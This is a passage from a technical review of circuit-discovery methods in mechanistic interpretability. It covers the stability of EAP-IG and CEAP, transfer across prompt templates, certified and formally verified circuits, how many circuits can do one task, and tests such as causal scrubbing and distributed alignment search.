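The circuits are still somewhat stable. Across 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, found with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared. The most common one, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, but only a handful of others appeared in more than 80%. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that overlap treats all edges as equally important, and that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core. For an individual edge, the share of circuits that include it is more useful than the average overlap, because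 readers can use it to decide which parts of a diagram to rely on.

### CEAP: steadier circuits, but not better ones

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces part of the instability to the way EAP-IG weights its gradients. It gives every step between the corrupted and the clean prompt the same weight, but an activation may change quickly on one part of the path and slowly on another. The proposed replacement, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change that happens at that step. With gₖ for the gradient and aₖ for the activation at step k of K, the scores are

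EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) · (1/K) Σ gₖ

CEAP: Σ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

The difference can reverse the order of two edges. Suppose one edge's activation changes by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three equal stretches of the path, while the gradient is 1, then 0, then 1. The edge contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 to the metric. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second edge changes steadily and contributes exactly 1, which is also its EAP-IG score. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge higher, although patching the second would change the metric more. CEAP gives 2/3 and 1, the right values. (The paper prints the EAP-IG scores as 10/3 and 3, which has no effect on the order.)

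CEAP provably gets the order right whenever the metric is a sum of separate contributions. In a transformer, later layers combine contributions in more complicated ways, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. A correct order also doesn't by itself imply stability, and a method can be stable while making the same mistake on every sample.

The evidence for stability comes from experiments on four models (the largest was Pythia-2.8B). For each of three tasks, the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, treating each template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other more than EAP-IG's did, or about as much. Both methods used 200 steps, whereas Hanna and colleagues used five, so CEAP's advantage may differ at the settings most researchers use.

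CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. On GPT-2 XL, it reached good faithfulness with fewer edges for nearly all the subject–verb templates, but results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. The researchers' explanation is that both methods score edges while the whole model moves from one prompt to the other, whereas testing a circuit holds the excluded edges at their corrupted values. The activations then no longer follow the path on which the scores were based. Agreement between samples is therefore evidence that the search gives stable results, but not that the circuit is more faithful.

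### When the template changes

More prompts from the same templates reduce sampling error, but new templates may need different edges. *Demystifying Variance* found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups.

One of their examples applies a 712-edge circuit from the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and", which calls for a plural verb, to "The teachers the parent", which calls for a singular one. The second prompt's own circuit has 754 edges and shares about 164 with the first, an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model favours the singular by 0.12 in probability, but the first prompt's circuit favours the plural by 0.22.

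This does not have to mean that the circuit pushes the answer the wrong way. The corrupted version of the second prompt, "The teachers the parents", calls for a plural verb, so a circuit that carried no useful information would also favour the plural. The overlap between the two circuits should also be low, because they have to carry information from different words. The first prompt pair changes the noun at the start of the sentence, and the second changes the later noun.

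The paper concludes more broadly that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because there is no end to the possible templates. It also found that models trained to have few nonzero weights, whose circuits are smaller, still used different circuits for different templates. As these models became sparser, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks.

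### One faithful circuit from two mechanisms

A circuit found on a mixture of prompts can hide such differences. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrate this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One is addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other is entity binding, in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then has to say what box D contains. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges:

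| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, and its edges show that it combines two mechanisms, though its scores don't. Of these edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. These circuits have tens of thousands of edges, out of around a million in the graph. A circuit limited to 200 edges would have less room for two mechanisms and might include only the one with the larger attribution scores.

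Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two in the IOI sentence, and found a circuit for each on 600 prompts. A circuit transfers to another variant if it does about as well there as that variant's own circuit. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants across three models:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
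|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Some of the failures on that task are large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

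Transfer in only one direction is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain the one for an easier variant. In one pair, the circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the circuit found on sums of two did not work on sums of three. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are stronger evidence. Even for those pairs, the allowance for noise covers only the choice of test prompts. A circuit found on another 600 prompts of the same variant might also fall short, and running that control would show how much of the failure is due to sampling.

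Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits transfer, 0.55 for pairs in which only one does, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither does.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits:

1. Compute EAP-IG scores for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
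3. Compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
4. Find one circuit per group in the usual way.

On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 small, clustering formed seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transfers, although the researchers had set the number of groups. But different circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of those seven pairs, and even random groups showed such a boundary in two. For the remaining 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, which seems right. Reporting faithfulness separately for every template is simpler, since it requires no clustering, and would expose the worst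 failures.

### Looking for the prompts where a circuit fails

An average over templates can still hide individual failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, instead look for the prompts on which a circuit fails worst. One bad prompt is enough to refute a claim that the circuit always matches the model, while finding none is weaker evidence in the claim's favor. If a circuit fails on 1% of prompts, a random test set of 300 will miss every failure about 5% of the time.

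The choice of score matters a great deal when searching for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. *Demystifying Variance* reports a subject–verb prompt for which a circuit of 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, while larger circuits missed it by as much as 80. Such extremes mostly come from near-zero denominators, and the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts. A search for the worst normalised score would therefore mostly find prompts on which the model's preference hardly changes between the clean and corrupted versions. Ranking prompts by the gap in logits or by KL divergence avoids this.

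### A guarantee against changes to the dataset

No amount of resampling can test every dataset a researcher might have used. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead. It covers every dataset that differs from the original by at most r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. The procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each prompt with probability p.
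2. Run the search on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge is selected.
4. Keep an edge if it is reliably selected in more than a share τ of the runs. Rule it out if it is reliably left out in more than that share. Otherwise, abstain.

The circuit consists of the edges kept in step 4, and the number of edits it can withstand is

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

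This works because each run deletes most of the prompts, and an edited prompt can influence a run only if it survives the deletion. With p = 0.95, the chance that at least one of nine edited prompts survives is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. An edge selected in more than 90% of runs must therefore still be selected in more than 53% of runs after nine edits. With ten edits, that share could fall just below half, so r is 9.

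The proof guarantees only that a majority of runs would still select the edge. The theorem's wording is stronger and suggests that the edge would certainly pass the 90% threshold again. A researcher who edited nine prompts and repeated the procedure could find that some edges had moved from "keep" to "abstain".

Anani and colleagues applied this to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, the only language model they tested, with 100 prompts per task. The certified circuits gave the right answer on every test prompt, as did the ordinary ones, but with fewer edges:

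| Task | Ordinary EAP-IG | Certified | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% of edges | 12.9% | 9 |
| IOI with longer prompts | 20% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Greater-Than | 4% | 1.0% | 50 |

The comparison favours certification somewhat, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of p and τ for each task and reported the best.

The larger guarantees are less impressive than they look. Covering 50 edits took a deletion probability of 0.99, so with 100 prompts, a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. Since an edge has to be selected in more than 90% of runs, the outcome depends on what the search returns when it has no data. The guarantee for IOI uses a deletion probability of 0.95, so a run keeps about five prompts on average and almost never ends up with none.

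The extra computation is modest if the researcher saves the scores for each prompt and reuses them. On ResNet-101, an image classifier, certification with 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds with saved scores and about 17 minutes without them, while a single ordinary search took 1.0 second. Reusing scores should also work for EAP-IG, which averages scores over prompts too, but saving about a million edge scores per prompt for an 8-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory.

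As with CEAP, stability is no evidence that the selected edges are the right ones.

### A guarantee for every input in a region

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares a circuit with its model using neural network verification, which calculates bounds on a network's possible outputs over a continuous range of inputs. The method joins the circuit and the model into one larger network, then uses a verifier to try to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ within that range.

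They do this in two ways. The first guarantee covers any input within a small distance of a given example, with the excluded components held at fixed values. The second keeps the input fixed and lets the excluded components take any values the full model would produce for some input within that distance. This second guarantee addresses the worry that a circuit looks faithful only under one particular ablation.

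The search starts with the whole model and tries to remove one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search guided by sampled inputs, on four sets of images:

| Images | Sampling: time | Sampling: circuits that hold across the region | Verification: time | Average size, sampling and verification |
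|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 612 s | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 991 s | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 180 s | 5.8 and 6.8 |

All the verified circuits hold across the region by construction, because the procedure rejects any removal it cannot prove safe. More interestingly, this guarantee adds only one to three components on average. When the excluded components could vary, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held.

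Verification can also strengthen claims that a circuit is minimal. Normally, a circuit that fails when any single component is removed may still work when two are removed together, because the two had cancelled each other out. Hadad and colleagues prove that if both guarantees hold over suitable regions, adding components can never break a faithful circuit. The simple search then ends with a circuit from which no set of components can be removed without breaking it.

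None of this yet works for language models. The networks were small image classifiers from the verification literature, and the circuits consisted of neurons or image filters. The search needs one proof for every component it tries to remove, which for GPT-2 small would mean 32,491 proofs about a much larger network. A proof about a small region of embeddings could also hold without covering any new prompt. A slightly altered image is still an image, but most points near a token's embedding don't correspond to any token, and replacing "Mary" with "Sarah" may move the embedding outside the region.

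## Is it the only circuit that does the job?

A search can return the same faithful circuit every time even if other circuits would work just as well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the researchers' criteria, which for circuits are usually high faithfulness and small size.

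### Trying every circuit in a tiny network

The only sure way to count the circuits that pass a test is to try them all, which is feasible only in very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 got every answer right.

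They then interpreted each circuit as a series of logic gates. An interpretation labels each neuron as a gate, such as AND or OR, and the labels have to fit the neurons' activations and each other. Often several labels fit. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5. The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

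Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for neurons that implement it. They then test whether replacing the neurons' activations changes the output just as replacing the algorithm's variables would. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons. Both algorithms passed perfectly, so even this causal test did not determine which one the network used.

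As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models use the same weights for an enormous number of tasks, so they may have fewer alternative circuits than these networks suggest. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

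These counts probably overstate the number of real alternatives. A working circuit often still works when a harmless edge is added, and the search counts both versions. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so it is fairly easy for a circuit to match the network's answers.

### Penalising edges that an earlier circuit used

Nobody can try every circuit in GPT-2 small, but a researcher can find one circuit and then look for another that is as different as possible. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does this by training a mask over the edges. Each edge e has an adjustable number lₑ, which the sigmoid function σ converts into a value between 0 and 1. A higher value makes the search more likely to keep the edge. Training minimises

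loss = fidelity + a · sparsity + b · completeness + c · overlap

where a, b and c are weights. The first three terms favour circuits that do the task, have few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. The overlap term is

overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e that earlier circuits used

where |E| is the number of edges in the model. Reusing an edge adds to the loss, but the search can still keep the edge if it helps enough with the task.

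For IOI, this method found two circuits, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289. With all edges outside it set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The two circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. The researchers call this close to chance, though two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On the other tasks, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

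The circuits have more nodes in common than edges, with a node overlap of 64%. But each includes about 70% of all nodes, so random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

The penalty is meant to make the circuits differ, so the researchers also ran the search without it, changing only the random starting values. Two such IOI circuits had an overlap of 18.5%, about twelve times what chance would give. These are the results for 20 circuits with and without the penalty:

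| Search | Average size | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |
| Without the penalty | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |

Requiring an edge to appear in all 20 circuits is very strict. If each run independently had a 90% chance of selecting an edge, the edge would appear in all 20 circuits only 12% of the time. The small intersection therefore doesn't rule out a much larger set of edges that most of the circuits contain. Even the 11 edges, which include the three-edge chain, solve most IOI prompts by themselves.

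Removal tests suggest that the two low-overlap circuits are not independent routes to the answer. After the researchers removed the first circuit, the model chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, although 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Removing the second circuit reduced accuracy to 45.8%. If the routes were independent, removing one should have left the other working. The 96 shared edges may be vital to both circuits, or each circuit may work only when most of the model is switched off. Removing just the shared edges would help to distinguish these explanations.

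The paper also reports that EAP returns different circuits when only the names in the IOI prompts change, and that these circuits overlap less as they get larger. The rule for solving the task doesn't depend on the names, so EAP is evidently not finding one fixed circuit for that rule. But this is weak evidence that many circuits work, because EAP's circuits did relatively poorly on IOI.

### A counting argument for low-overlap circuits

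*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose every edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt, whatever other edges are present. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' effects, and different sets of edges can have the same sum. From the numbers 1 to 6, for example, the pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 all add up to 7 without sharing a number.

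The proof extends this idea to circuits with s edges:

1. Write the effect of each circuit as a list of D numbers, one for each logit on each prompt.
2. Let B be the largest effect that any edge has on any of these numbers. Each total must lie between −sB and sB.
3. Divide this range into intervals of width δ. The D numbers can then fall into at most about (2sB/δ + 1)^D combinations of intervals.
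4. If there are more circuits than combinations, at least two circuits must share a combination, so their effects differ by at most δ on every number.
5. If one combination contains enough circuits, they cannot all overlap heavily, so at least two of them have little overlap.

Finally, the proof assumes that the model's top answer leads the runner-up by a minimum margin on every prompt. If a circuit changes each logit by less than half that margin, the top answer stays the same.

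The assumption that effects add up is doubtful here. It leaves out normalisation and treats the model as linear. Linearity is most plausible for small changes, but these circuits are made by setting about 97% of the edges to zero.

A more serious gap is that the counting shows only that two circuits behave like each other, which could also be true of two useless circuits. The proof separately assumes that the circuits' logits stay close to the model's, which is much of what needs to be proved. The counting can still establish that if a task has enough faithful circuits, some of them must have little overlap.

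The guarantee also fails when there are too many prompts. The proof uses only one edge for each head and MLP, or 156 edges in GPT-2 small, which gives about 10^47 possible circuits. If each prompt produces one number, sorted into ten intervals, 47 prompts give more combinations of intervals than there are circuits. The full graph has about 10^1,937 circuits of 1,000 edges, which extends the limit to around 1,900 prompts. Low-overlap circuits could still exist beyond that limit, since effects on similar prompts tend to be correlated. The argument is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks with few distinct prompts.

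### Different circuits that work on each other's prompts

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, also finds many different circuits for one task but argues that they reflect the same mechanism. The task is copying, in which the model continues a repeated sequence. The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data and added a mixed condition that samples words by frequency. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

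Copying a rare word follows the same rule as copying a common one, but the circuits differed:

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

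Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently. Yet the circuits work almost as well on other bands as on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, they averaged 88% accuracy on the band they came from and 86% on the others. (These averages hide an asymmetry. Circuits found on rarer words got 92% on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words got only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.)

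Larger models have a substantial common core if an edge has to appear in only three of the five conditions, although the last column of the table suggests that they hardly have one under the strict definition. In the four models above 70M, adding the edges that meet this looser requirement closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. If the five conditions had produced unrelated circuits, hardly any edge would have appeared in three of them.

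The core also contains the heads one would expect. Researchers already knew that models copy sequences using heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the typical induction attention pattern are in the core shared by all five conditions.

The paper also reports, as a headline result, that adding "band-specific" edges to the strict core helps other bands 81% to 97% as much as the edges' own band. It defines these as edges found in only one condition, but the test seems to have added every circuit edge outside the core, including edges that several bands share. In every model, the reported gain on a circuit's own band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, yet the paper says elsewhere that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. If the test did add all of those edges, it confirms that complete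 circuits transfer but provides little evidence about edges unique to one band.

A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. On average, edges found in at least three of five conditions kept all or nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

### A control with two real mechanisms

Successful transfer is informative only if the test can also fail, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy what came next. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the context and give the answer it memorised for that word during training.

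Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, the researchers confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model. Ablating the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying but not recall, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the opposite. They then ran the same ACDC procedure on these six models as on the Pythia models:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
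|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Benefit on the other prompts, relative to the circuit's own | 0.999 | −0.06 |

The first comparison uses complete circuits on new prompts for the same rule. The second uses only the edges that each rule adds to a shared core. Given the sizes of the circuits, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.14 between rules. The procedure therefore correctly detected two mechanisms.

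This control is useful, but it doesn't distinguish between mechanisms that compute the same function, which is the case that matters most for uniqueness. Copying and recall require different answers to otherwise identical prompts, so a circuit for one should fail at the other. If two mechanisms computed the same function, both would succeed and their circuits would transfer perfectly. Wang and colleagues' imagined model with two identical circuits is an extreme example. Transfer can show that a circuit isn't specialised for rare words, but not that two circuits reach their answers in the same way.

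The researchers also took the residual stream at the final token of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the right answer to the first prompt at least 94% of the time. But these results come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the stream may contain little more than the answer. The bands evidently store the answer in the same format, but they could still compute it differently. The location of the induction heads is better evidence for a single mechanism, because it concerns the steps that lead to the answer.

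### Why the two studies disagree about a core

The two studies differ in almost every choice that affects overlap:

| | GPT-2 small, IOI | Pythia, copying |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | A penalty on reuse, or new random starting values | New words and new prompts |
| Values on excluded edges | Zero | From a corrupted prompt |
| Overlap of two circuits | 4.1% with the penalty, 18.5% without | 37% to 80% on average |
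| Definition of the core | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least three of five conditions |

The penalty explains only part of the difference, since circuits found without it also had little in common. An experiment in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* suggests that the overlap between circuits depends heavily on the kind of ablation. When ACDC tested the attention heads in different orders on IOI, the edges found in every circuit made up about half of the average circuit with patching (174 edges), but only about 14% with zero ablation (302 edges). There may be many interchangeable ways to supply the general information that zero ablation removes and patching leaves in place.

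The score that the search optimises also affects how much the circuits overlap. When circuits had to match all of the model's predictions, Edge Pruning found IOI circuits with an overlap of at least 0.34 between any two. When they only had to favour the right answer, the lowest overlap was 0.06, and the circuits were smaller, with 320 edges on average instead of 499. Matching every prediction is more demanding, so presumably fewer circuits can do it. Researchers who claim that "many circuits do the job" therefore need to state how strictly they defined the job.

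The remaining disagreement is about what counts as the same mechanism. Suppose two circuits use the same induction heads, but information reaches the heads directly in one circuit and through an additional MLP in the other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* would count two mechanisms, because the edges differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* would probably count one, because the circuits work on the same prompts and the same heads do the copying. A single circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues found a faithful circuit that combined the mechanisms for addition and entity binding.

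The Pythia paper distinguishes between a search that gives unstable results, a task that several minimal circuits can perform, and a model that really uses several independent routes. It presents its results as direct evidence for the first two, but as only consistent with the third.

### A core can be shared by unrelated tasks

We may learn little about the task even from a stable core. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. These circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, not edges. The researchers selected the top 10% of components for each prompt, then built each task's circuit from the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

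With EAP-IG, the circuits look stable by one measure, since a median of 89% of a single prompt's components also belonged to the task's circuit. But circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, and removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less than removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. These components may do general processing that the model needs for almost any text.

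The attribution method affected the circuit more than the task did. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks.

When the researchers used individual MLP neurons instead of whole components, the pattern reversed. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons. But the task's circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt. Edges between whole components could behave differently from both the components and the neurons, so these results do not show that the Pythia core is generic. Its concentration of induction heads suggests that at least part of it is specific to copying. Comparing it with the core for subject–verb agreement would show how much of it the two tasks do not share.

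### What "this is the circuit" would require

According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a faithful circuit may be only one of several. An edge's absence from it doesn't show that the edge is irrelevant, because another equally good circuit may depend on that edge. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a researcher can still describe one mechanism, but should base the description on edges that recur in most runs and the steps they carry out, and read little into edges found in a single run. That paper recommends at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.

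Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation has a practical purpose. A circuit that predicts a model's mistakes is useful even if another circuit predicts them equally well. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answer, or who wants to disable a behaviour and needs to know whether another circuit could still produce it.

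It is easy to look for another circuit that does the same job as a small one found by edge attribution. For a circuit of 200 edges, a researcher can remove those edges from the ranking, build a second circuit from the remaining edges with the same selection rule, and test both on new prompts. If the second does about as well, the first is not the only circuit that does the job. If the second fails, a better search might still find one that works. Training a mask with a penalty for including the original 200 edges would be a stronger test.

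If a second circuit also does the task, the next step is to remove each circuit from the full model separately, and then both together. If the model still does the task when either one is removed but fails when both are, that is good evidence that each circuit can replace the other. If removing either one makes the model fail, as with the two IOI circuits that share 96 edges, they are not independent routes, however few edges they have in common.

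## Does the account of what the circuit computes hold up?

Researchers who explain a circuit claim that its edges suffice for the behaviour and that those edges perform a particular computation. A faithfulness score supports only the first claim. For example, if one researcher said that the three-edge IOI chain identifies the person who receives the milk, and another said that it counts names, both would report the same score because they are describing the same edges.

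Prompts that mention each name twice could distinguish these two accounts. A more direct test is to replace values inside the circuit and check whether the account correctly predicts what happens.

### Swaps that should change nothing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that swaps values an account treats as equivalent. If the account is right, the swaps should not change the model's behaviour. The account must be written as a small graph, with each step matched to a part of the model.

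A simple account of IOI has two steps. Heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads, record whether the first or the second name is the repeated one. The name movers then copy the other name to the output. With all prompts from one template, the test goes as follows:

1. Pick a reference prompt, such as the usual one about Mary and John in which John gives the milk. The score will be the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".
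2. According to the account, the output needs only the name that the name movers copy. Take their output from a second prompt with the same answer, such as one about Tom and Mary in which Tom gives the milk. Take everything else that reaches the output from a random prompt.
3. On the second prompt, the name movers supposedly need only the two names and the record that the first one repeats. Take the record from a third prompt in which the first name repeats, such as one about Anna and Peter in which Anna gives the milk. Take the name movers' remaining inputs from another random prompt.
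4. Finish the run, repeat with many other prompts, and average the scores.

If the account is right, the name movers receive a signal from the third prompt that the first name repeats, so they copy the second name in the second prompt, "Mary". The model should favour "Mary" about as strongly as usual, even though its activations come from several different sentences.

An ordinary faithfulness test makes only the replacements from random prompts, while the other swaps test the explanation. Suppose a rival account held that the S-inhibition heads record which name repeats, not its position. Step 3 could then use any prompt that repeats "Tom", including one in which Tom is the second name. If the heads record position, the name movers would then copy the first name of the second prompt, "Tom", and the rival account would score lower than the original, even though both use the same edges.

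More specific accounts permit more swaps, so they tend to score lower. Redwood Research tested an account of a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. In this account, three heads pass the relevant information to the output. Adding an explanation of how two of them work gave a score of 88%, where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. Explaining the third head instead gave 84%, and explaining all three gave 72%. A simple account of induction heads recovered 35% of performance. This rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include several other routes for information.

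It is hard to say how high a score should be. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, said a few months later that it was unclear how to interpret the numbers. In a later review, he called the results for IOI mediocre and said that few people had adopted the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad, which seems a point in its favour.

Causal scrubbing can still accept a wrong account. It cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the prompts, such as being the recipient and being the name that occurs once. It also allows swaps only between exactly equal values, so it is awkward to use for continuous quantities. An account that ignores parts of the model that work against the answer can score too well, and the same problem affects faithfulness scores.

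### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal abstraction, a related framework, also tests swaps that should change the answer. The researcher writes the account as an algorithm, then changes one of its variables and the matching part of the model in the same way. This is called an interchange intervention.

One test of the IOI account replaces the S-inhibition heads' output in the sentence where John gives the milk with their output from the sentence about Anna and Peter. The matching swap in the algorithm changes the variable from "the second name repeats" to "the first name repeats", so the algorithm treats "Mary" as the repeated name and answers "John". If the account is right, the model should also switch to "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

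The researcher has to know where the model stores the variable. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, testing the wrong locations can miss structure that is really there. A variable may also occupy only one direction in a vector, or be spread over several heads. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore uses gradient descent to learn a direction v for which the swaps work. If a is the activation in the current run and a′ the one from the other prompt, the patched activation is

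a + (v · a′ − v · a) v

where v has length 1. Only the component along v changes.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for where GPT-2 small represents the position of the repeated name. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 had an accuracy of about 70%, compared with about 48% in the combined output of that layer's attention heads and 0% in any single head. An account that assigned the whole signal to one head would therefore be wrong, even if that head were in the circuit.

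### A direction that works for the wrong reason

A learned direction can change the answer as predicted without being the one the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first also holds it but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

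Suppose x is 1 and we patch from a run where x is 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, as if we had patched the third unit. The difference in the unconnected first unit activates the dormant second unit. Someone who saw only the output could conclude that the network stores its number in the first two units.

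Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern on IOI. They used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names. If the logit difference falls by more than 100%, the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.

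| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction, without the part that can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction, without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
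| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

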